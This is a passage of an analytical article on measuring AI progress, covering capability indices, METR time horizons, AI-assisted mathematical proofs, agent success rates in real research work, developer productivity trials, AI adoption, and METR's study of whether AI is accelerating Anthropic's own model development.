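| Release | Score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds | Growth in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | | | |
| 2 | 60% | 10 | 0.41 | 20% |
| 3 | 70% | 10 | 0.44 | 17% |
| 4 | 80% | 10 | 0.54 | 14% |
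| 5 | 90% | 10 | 0.81 | 12.5% |

All three columns describe the same five sets of answers. Progress is steady in percentage points. It accelerates in log-odds, which the ECI uses, with the last step twice as large as the first. It slows down when measured by the percentage growth in correct answers.

The ECI's equal steps come from the logistic curve, which Epoch uses because it is conventional. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. Lewis accepts that choosing another curve would change only details, such as the gap between two neighbouring models, and leave the broad trend much the same.

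Lewis's objection to the break in 2024 is more serious. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. He finds that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. If researchers began testing the skills that the new models were good at, the index could have started rising faster without a comparable change in general ability.

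METR's time horizon may have a similar flaw. Its trend steepens roughly where models finish the single-step tasks and start to make progress on the longer ones, and the longer tasks may separate models more sharply. The two breaks would then share a cause, and their agreement would be weak evidence that progress sped up. Epoch looked for the break in other data and found it in a subset of maths benchmarks and in time horizons, but not on WeirdML, a single benchmark. This pattern fits Lewis's explanation, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive.

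Lewis also objects to treating time horizons as amounts of capability. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was more than twice that of Opus 4.5. If every extra minute represented the same amount of progress, that single update brought more progress than the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe. The argument relies on intuition, though, and it is weaker for the 80% horizon, which the same update raised by only 40%.

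Some claims do not depend on the choice of scale. Stretching or squeezing a scale does not change the order of the models. A dated prediction about a particular task, such as "An AI system will pass this exam by June," is true or false regardless of the scale.

Some comparisons of speed also hold on any scale. If one company's models took a year to get from one level to another and a rival's took six months to cover the same range, the rival was twice as fast. The choice of scale affects the comparison only when the ranges differ, as they do when we compare AI's progress before and after 2024.

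The break is also harder to dismiss than its size, because a smooth change of scale can bend a straight line into a curve but can't put a sudden corner in it. Something changed in 2024, either in the models or the tests.

Defenders of these measures also argue that because employers pay for work by the hour, doubling the length of task a model can do is a meaningful step, whether or not it doubles anything we would call intelligence. Lewis considers this argument and replies that time horizons are only loosely linked to economic value. Epoch maintains that equal steps on the ECI are equal steps in capability, but grants that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index.

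One can also judge a scale by its usefulness. If a straight line fitted to past ECI scores keeps predicting the scores of new models, the index is good for forecasting, even if convention sets the size of its steps. Early thermometers also gave conflicting readings, and physicists improved them long before they had a full theory of heat.

Lewis seems right that "AI progress has doubled in speed" has no definite meaning by itself, though "METR's doubling time has halved" and "the ECI is rising by 14 points a year" do. Each of these two statements can support a forecast about the same measure, but a claim about capability in general requires further evidence.

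### What can replace a saturated test?

The usual response is a harder test, but models eventually reach its ceiling too, and its scores are hard to compare with the old ones. OpenAI has proposed a measure without this ceiling. According to thezvi, OpenAI published in November how the perplexity of its models had improved during pretraining, the stage in which they learn from large amounts of text, and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is, on average, about the next piece of text, so lower is better. It measures prediction precisely, but nobody knows how much a given improvement adds to a model's ability to do useful work.

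Open mathematical problems avoid several faults of ordinary benchmarks. They have no answer key that could leak or be wrong, and mathematicians won't run out of them for a long time. But they are poor measures of capability. A problem may have stayed unsolved for decades because it is extremely hard or because few people tried it, and often nobody can tell which until someone solves it. Companies also choose which successes to announce, and readers can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many attempts failed.

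### The mathematical results of 2026

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* dates the start of a rapid run of results to May, when OpenAI announced that a model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. In September the company claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude.

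Outsiders have checked some of these claims much more thoroughly than others. In November, mathematicians thought OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof appeared correct but had not yet fully vetted it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same problem on 20 November, and Understanding AI mentions no outside check of it. Anthropic claims to have proved that VP is not equal to VNP, an algebraic version of the P versus NP problem, and thezvi mentions no outside check of that proof either.

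Even the number of results in the October release is unclear. Understanding AI counts 706, while the summary of Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* reports more than 350 findings and says some of the papers were later corrected or withdrawn. That summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence on both points.

The most striking result in the October release concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, are complex numbers with real part exactly 1/2. The function is closely connected to how often prime numbers occur. OpenAI claimed a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. According to *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026), one of OpenAI's manuscripts claims that no zeros have a real part above 7/8, and another gives the weaker limit of 11/12.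 Alexander Dunn, a mathematician at Georgia Tech, said in October that he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it. If Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis holds, both limits are true, but OpenAI's arguments for them could still be wrong.

### Who has checked the Riemann proof?

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A small program called the kernel checks the proof using only basic rules of logic. Like any software, the kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written several versions in different languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

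The Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop the language and its main mathematics library, certified the proof the next day. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their statement. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also published a record of his own checks, described in unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

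| Question | Who has checked | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Is it really the Riemann hypothesis that the code proves? | Lean and Mathlib communities, with two comparison tools | Yes, the statement matches the one already in Mathlib |
| Does every step follow? | The communities and Sutherland, with several independent checkers | Yes, in all 175,187 files |
| Does the proof rely on extra assumptions? | Sutherland | No, only on Lean's three standard axioms |
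| Does it cover the generalised hypothesis? | Sutherland | Yes for Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes the zeta function, but not for wider families |

The formal statement needs checking because a program can confirm only that a proof establishes what the code states. A subtly altered definition could make an easy theorem look like a famous one. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, warned of this before the checks had finished, as quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, though he was already "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was right. The timing of the formal statement gives good protection against this problem. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's proof.

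A few checks took longer. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), Sutherland's own run of the official kernel on the complete exported proof was still in progress on 22 November, although the communities' statement lists that kernel among the programs that had accepted the proof. None of the finished checks had found an error. The proof has since been shortened to about 76,000 lines. Thezvi credits Anthropic, using Claude, with shortening it, while Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, credits a team of mathematicians who also judged the proof correct.

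The proof is therefore almost certainly valid, but mathematicians don't yet understand it. Alpöge published only a four-page note in ordinary language, and one expert told Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that mathematicians know it is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". Until they do, they can't tell whether Claude invented new concepts or combined known methods on an enormous scale.

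The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules require a solution to be published and then win general acceptance over at least two years.

A rival proof is at a much earlier stage. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a 900-page draft on the same day and used no AI. His former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad, thinks it is credible and has no major gaps. Masullo says it isn't yet fit for submission.

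The Riemann proof is strong but narrow evidence of AI capability. It shows more clearly than any benchmark score that an AI system can contribute to work beyond what mathematicians had managed in 167 years. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. But this was one expert working with an unreleased model on one problem, so we can't infer how often such a pair would succeed, or how far Claude would have got with a less skilled partner.

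## Why does AI look weaker in real work than on tests?

OpenAI's records of its own staff's work give some idea of how often AI succeeds at research, which a single proof can't show. The company's researchers hand many tasks to coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often these agents succeed without human help. From March to October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

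These rates improved quickly but are much lower than METR's results would suggest. METR's November update gave the best public models a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours. If these models' 80% horizon is a fifth as long, as was typical in METR's 2025 paper, the models should complete about 90% of three-hour tasks and 84% of six-hour ones.

Success also varies widely by kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with others from the same report that appear in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site ixbt.

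| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, so they may overlap with the narrower ones.

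### How OpenAI estimated success

According to OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, whereas METR times people on most of its tasks. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which makes the success rates too high if agents do worse on work that is hard to judge. Mistakes that the classifier misses would have the same effect, and TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can need substantial correction.

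The September figures aren't comparable with the November ones because they count a task as successful even if a person stepped in to help. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed such help at least once. OpenAI also updated its method between the two reports.

The rise from March to October may partly reflect a change in which tasks researchers chose to delegate, as OpenAI warns. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 20% to 40% of what researchers delegate, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 47%, even though the agents haven't improved. Something like this may have happened, since monitoring and technical help, which have the two highest success rates in the table, were among the kinds of work where agent use grew notably between January and August.

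The success rate could also understate the improvement, because researchers may delegate harder tasks of the same length as they come to trust agents. OpenAI says that researchers were delegating more high-level work over time. We don't know whether this bias was larger than the opposite one.

### Is real work 30 to 40 times harder?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmarks imply the same success rate on tasks of about nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long). Google published data similar to OpenAI's for a single period, with its Gemini Argon model.

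Naam extrapolated those longer horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than taking them from direct tests. He used a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The result for OpenAI is still plausible, because at the usual ratio a 50% horizon of 40 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about eight hours.

We can also use OpenAI's published success rates to roughly check the 16-minute figure. We treat the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and draw METR's S-shaped curve through the two rates.

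| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure matches Naam's, but it is sensitive to small changes in the data, because the curve has to extend far below two hours to reach 80%. If the success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes.

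The gap between METR's tasks and OpenAI's real ones looks much larger at an 80% standard than at 50%, where it is about 18-fold. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. In the rough calculation above, the 80% horizon also grew slowly, but the 50% horizon doubled every five months, not much slower than every 3.6 months on METR's tasks.

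Unclear requests could explain this difference. Suppose 10% of requests are so vague or impossible that an agent can't succeed at them. To succeed at 80% of all requests, it must succeed at 89% of the others. On the October curve, that would cut the 80% horizon by about two thirds and the 50% horizon by less than a third. If 20% of requests were like this, even a perfect agent would succeed at only 80%. Better models would then keep raising the 50% horizon but hardly change the 80% horizon.

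Naam adjusted for unclear or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools, so his figure of 16 minutes is higher than the one OpenAI's data give directly. He says that uncertainty about the size of this adjustment does not change any of his conclusions much. Even so, an 80% horizon can depend as much on the quality of the requests as on the agent's ability.

The gap also depends on whose time sets the length of a task. METR's times come from people new to the project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small test. OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take. If they are for someone who already knows the project, much of the gap comes from the two organizations defining task length differently. Dividing Naam's 33-fold gap by 5 to 18 leaves a gap of about two- to sevenfold. Naam accepts that familiarity could account for up to a tenfold difference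 and notes that his gaps are larger. However, allowing for a tenfold difference leaves a three- or fourfold gap, which is small enough for unclear requests to explain much of it.

Horizons of 9 and 16 minutes also fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Fithian found that task length hardly affects difficulty. If the same is true of real work, a slight improvement could raise an 80% horizon from 9 minutes to more than 30, so the difference between Google's and OpenAI's figures may mean very little.

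The gap is probably real. OpenAI itself says that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original ones, according to Newsroom America. But the gap seems more likely to be several-fold than 30- or 40-fold. Its size matters for planning because, if horizons in real work doubled every 3.6 months, a fivefold gap would close in about eight months and a 33-fold gap in about 18.

### What do tests leave out?

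Tests leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Witkin quotes METR's list of how its tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every task, so the tasks can't be very open-ended or require much judgement about what is valuable. None involves coordinating or competing with other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource or can be ruined by a single mistake.

At work, people may not know what the task is until they have started. Goals change along the way, and Lee notes that colleagues may disagree about whether a finished job was done well. A benchmark needs a fixed answer to score against, so it can't easily include such a job.

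In August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real open-source software projects. The model's code passed the projects' automatic tests in 38% of cases, but none of it was ready for the projects to accept. The code often worked but lacked adequate documentation, tests of its own or the quality maintainers expect. That model is now old, so the gap may have changed, but automatic tests would miss the same faults in a newer model's code.

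How well AI performs also depends on the kind of work. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. In some kinds of work, the length of a task may not predict success at all. OpenAI built a benchmark called SWE-Lancer from paid freelance programming jobs and found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. The note's author doesn't know why, since price should roughly reflect the hours involved.

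METR says that it, like most benchmark designers, mainly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years, because a test that no model passes for ten years is useless for tracking progress. This probably favours the kinds of work at which AI is about to improve. If so, scores on new benchmarks will rise faster than success across all the work that people do.

### Work that needs judgement

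For its November update, METR added tasks that depend on judgement and offer no quick feedback. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR did see signs of improvement. It rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Both findings may be true, because a design can meet a minimum standard without being useful. Matt Putz, who worked on the update by Kinniment and colleagues, expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish. With a few human raters and no answer key, even a large improvement could be hard to tell from a change in the raters' taste.

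Models are probably weaker at real work than on tests because of how companies train them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, works well for programming and mathematics because a program can run the code or check the answer in seconds. A model can therefore learn from a huge number of attempts, nearly all of them graded correctly.

Choosing a research direction is harder to grade, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good, and even then a good idea may have failed through bad luck. Companies can ask people or other AI models to grade the attempts, but this gives a weaker signal. If a grader is right 70% of the time, good answers earn a reward 70% of the time and bad ones 30%, so the average difference in reward is 40% as large as with a perfect grader. If the grader also has a consistent bias, such as favoring confident answers, more training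 will strengthen that bias in the model.

The main question in disputes about the gap is perhaps how far skill at checkable work carries over to other work. If it carries over well, the gap should shrink as models improve at programming and mathematics. Otherwise, companies will need new training methods for work that needs judgement, and the trend on METR's older tasks will be a poor guide to when models can do that work. The improvement at designing tests suggests some skill carries over, but is too little evidence to show how much.

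Some real work is easy to check, and agents already do it very well. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects, mostly in biology, in which researchers used agents to repair or rewrite scientific programs. One agent-built tool cut a quality-control job from more than 15 hours to 15 minutes. Another project rebuilt a program of over 20,000 lines that matches fragments of genetic material to their place in a genome. The old program served as an answer key, and the new version matched its results in more than 99.8% of cases on 10,000 fragments from yeast. But the agents couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, so the researchers spent less of their time writing code and more of it checking.

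### Does AI make software developers faster?

An agent that fails half the time can still save time if its work is quick to check. Suppose a developer gives an agent a three-hour task, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent has failed. With a 46% success rate, the developer saves time on average if checking takes less than 46% of three hours, or about 83 minutes. With the March rate of 23%, checking would have to take less than about 41 minutes.

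METR tested the overall effect in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. For each task, METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, most of them used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

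| | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers spent about 119 minutes with it but thought they had spent about 80. They accepted less than 44% of the code that the AI suggested, so they spent much of their time reading and discarding the rest. They were also unusually hard to help because they knew the projects well. A newcomer to the same code would probably have gained more from AI. The same effect of familiarity makes METR's horizons look long.

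The slowdown applies to a small group using early-2025 tools and is no longer a good estimate of AI's effect. The difference between felt and measured speed is likely to be a more lasting result, because it shows that developers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up their work or slows it down. Surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them are therefore weak evidence.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and described the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. METR considered the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had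 held back certain tasks to avoid having to do them without AI.

This selection would make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and does nothing for the rest. The true saving is 20%. If the developer keeps two of those four out of the trial, the measured saving is only 12.5%. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. METR has since tried other methods, including automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave.

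Even when programmers produce more code, users may not get much more software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

One explanation is that writing code is only part of producing software. If coding took 36% of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times as fast, while everything else took as long as before, releases would rise by 30%. The remaining 64% would include deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it with users. Another possibility is that much of the extra activity has little value, for instance because agents split the same work into more pieces. The flat downloads have a further explanation, since people have only so much use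 for new software however quickly companies release it. (Whether AI speeds up AI research as a whole is a separate question, because experiments and computing power can hold research back too.)

### How fast does AI spread?

Even if AI could do a job perfectly, organisations would need time to put it to use. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record for autonomy won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control.

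The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world greatly, but over decades. New AI methods have an economic effect only after companies turn them into products and people reorganise their work around those products. Narayanan and Kapoor think this last stage goes only as fast as people and institutions change, however fast the models improve. It is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because laws and professional standards require evidence that a system is safe.

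One example is a program the company Epic made to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but much worse in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it detected were ones doctors had already found. Nobody could have learned this from the test score, and hospitals that have been through this have good reason to be slow to adopt AI.

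The best-known historical parallel is the electrification of factories, which Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not supply half until about 1920. Early adopters often replaced a steam engine with one large motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines, so their savings were modest. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories could then spread out on a single floor and arrange machines in the order of the work. This layout required new buildings, so companies whose old plants still ran well had little reason to hurry. Manufacturing productivity did not grow rapidly until the 1920s.

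AI may have a similar problem. A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory that replaced its steam engine and kept the belts. The gains may come only after the company redesigns its work, and nobody knows yet what the best design is.

Regular US Census Bureau surveys suggest that businesses are adopting AI at a moderate pace. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Both figures come from the same version of the question, which matters because the bureau changed the wording in late 2025. It had asked about AI used in producing goods or services, and about 10% of firms said yes. When it asked instead about AI in any business function, the share was much higher. Comparing figures from before and after the change would make it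 look as if adoption had nearly doubled within months.

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. If the share of firms using AI follows such a curve at the current pace, it will reach 50% in a little over three years, and the rise from 5% to 50% will have taken about eight. Electric motors took about 20 years to cover the same range. But the two measures aren't equivalent, because the figure for motors is the share of factory power that came from electricity, while the figure for AI is a count of firms, in which one that used AI once to draft an advertisement counts as much as one that has rebuilt its business around it.

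There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. Most people already own the devices they need to use it, and employees can start without waiting for their employer. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that 39% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. The internet reached about 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and personal computers reached about the same level three years after the first IBM PC. Electric motors had to be built and installed, but a better AI model can reach every user overnight. AI can also do some of the work of adapting to AI, as agents did when they rewrote old scientific software.

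Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counting users exaggerates the spread of AI, because many people use it only occasionally. They cite an estimate that generative AI assisted with 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours in the United States. That estimate dates from 2024, when the tools were much weaker, so the share has probably grown. Their objection still applies to any count of users, including the Census figures.

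AI use can increase very quickly where the conditions are right. Until June 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for less total time than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them. But OpenAI's staff are experts in AI, have generous access to it and do a lot of work that a computer can check. A hospital has none of these advantages, and its mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger for medicine than for software, and an average across the economy will hide the difference.

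## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI companies can adopt AI faster than almost any other organisation, and one thing they use it for is building better AI. If this makes their research much faster, past trends will underestimate future progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months. ("R&D" is research and development.)

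### How the feedback would work

A better model helps researchers write code, run experiments and analyse the results, so they get research done faster. Some of that research improves the methods for training models, which makes the next model better. Researchers then use that model, and the cycle repeats, a process called recursive self-improvement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves the term for a system that designs its successor without human help, but the cycle can also run while people direct the research.

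For growth to sustain itself, each gain must lead to a further gain at least as large. Suppose a new training method raises the best model's score on some index by 10 points, and research done with that model adds 5 points to the next model, beyond what people would have achieved without it. If every gain leads to another half as large, the gains shrink quickly and total 20 points, including the first 10. If every gain leads to another at least as large, the total grows without limit.

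| Size of each gain relative to the one before | First four gains, in points | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 | 50 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 | No limit |

These ratios already account for diminishing returns. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so the same amount of extra research usually produces less improvement later. The ratio falls below 1 unless better models add enough research to make up for this. It can also change over time, rising as AI takes over more of the work and falling when research has to wait for computing power.

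A loop with a ratio below 1 can still speed up progress a great deal. A ratio of 0.5 doubles the progress that comes from everything else, such as bigger data centres and people's own ideas, and a ratio of 0.8 multiplies it by five. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report and criticised Anthropic for not considering that AI might greatly accelerate AI research before it could do all of it alone.

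### METR's study of Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

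METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

METR also drew on evidence it could not publish. Its staff disagreed, but most of those on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

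Theory would not suggest this acceleration, according to METR's reasoning in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the study's opening. Returns to research diminish, and progress depends on increasing computing power, so a clear acceleration would probably require remarkable growth in some other input. METR is confident that the computing power used for training did not start growing faster. It guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

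People still run AI research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could soon change.

### Why unreleased models change the estimate

The newest models in METR's data are not available to the public. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July and the last in September or October. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, a released model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer, unreleased models.

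Public releases can hide an acceleration if a company starts holding its models back for longer. Suppose a company's research doubles in speed on 1 January, when its public models are one month behind its internal ones. By the end of December, they are six months behind. Over the year, the public sees one month of progress made at the old speed and six months made at the new speed, which is equal to 13 months at the old speed. The public trend therefore hardly changes, even though the company's research is moving twice as fast.

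METR avoids this problem by using the date a model became available to most Anthropic employees. According to Brinsa, this puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline. But the result depends heavily on a few models at the end of a short series, and nobody outside Anthropic can test them. The update that Kinniment and colleagues published two weeks later covers only public models, so it can't confirm the scores.

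### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists some of what was removed, including estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

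Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that describing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR worries about. The information is also commercially sensitive.

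His argument may be right, but it has a serious drawback. Readers can at least compare the AECI result with Epoch's public index. They have no such comparison for the claim that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, which matters more for recursive self-improvement, so accepting that claim mostly means trusting METR.

There are some reasons for that trust. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing data. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. But METR also acknowledged an incentive not to criticise redactions, since a group that does so may lose access to companies in future.

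Anthropic's models could also have improved faster, without any extra help from AI, if the company had moved computing power from safety work to work on capabilities. Nothing published suggests that it did, but Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between the two partway through the study, before METR had reached a conclusion.

### What METR thinks it may have got wrong

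METR gives reasons its estimate could be too high. The AECI depends on tasks that are easy to grade. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR warns that the acceleration might be limited to such tasks. Messier work, where success is hard to define, might not have sped up as much. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

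The estimate could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. As Anthropic automates more research tasks, progress may speed up again.

METR also notes that the benchmarks behind the index are increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores less reliable. Lewis's objection to comparing rates across different parts of a scale applies here too, because Anthropic's recent models cover a higher range of the index than its older ones. The 1.9-fold speedup on the AECI may therefore not hold on another equally reasonable scale.

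### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR's two main figures give a rough estimate of AI's own contribution. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has added 0.72 times the old rate (80% of 0.9). AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, and the other causes alone would make it about 1.2 times as fast.

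The uncertainty in both figures makes a large difference.

| Overall pace compared with the old rate | Share of the speed-up due to AI | Pace with AI's contribution alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 50% | 1.15 times |
| 1.9 times | 50% | 1.45 times |
| 1.9 times | 80% | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 80% | 2.6 times |

The 1.7 also combines figures from different periods. METR's 80% is for October 2026, but the 1.9 covers the whole year since October 2025, when AI probably contributed less at the start than at the end.

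### Why a 12-fold uplift need not mean 12-fold progress

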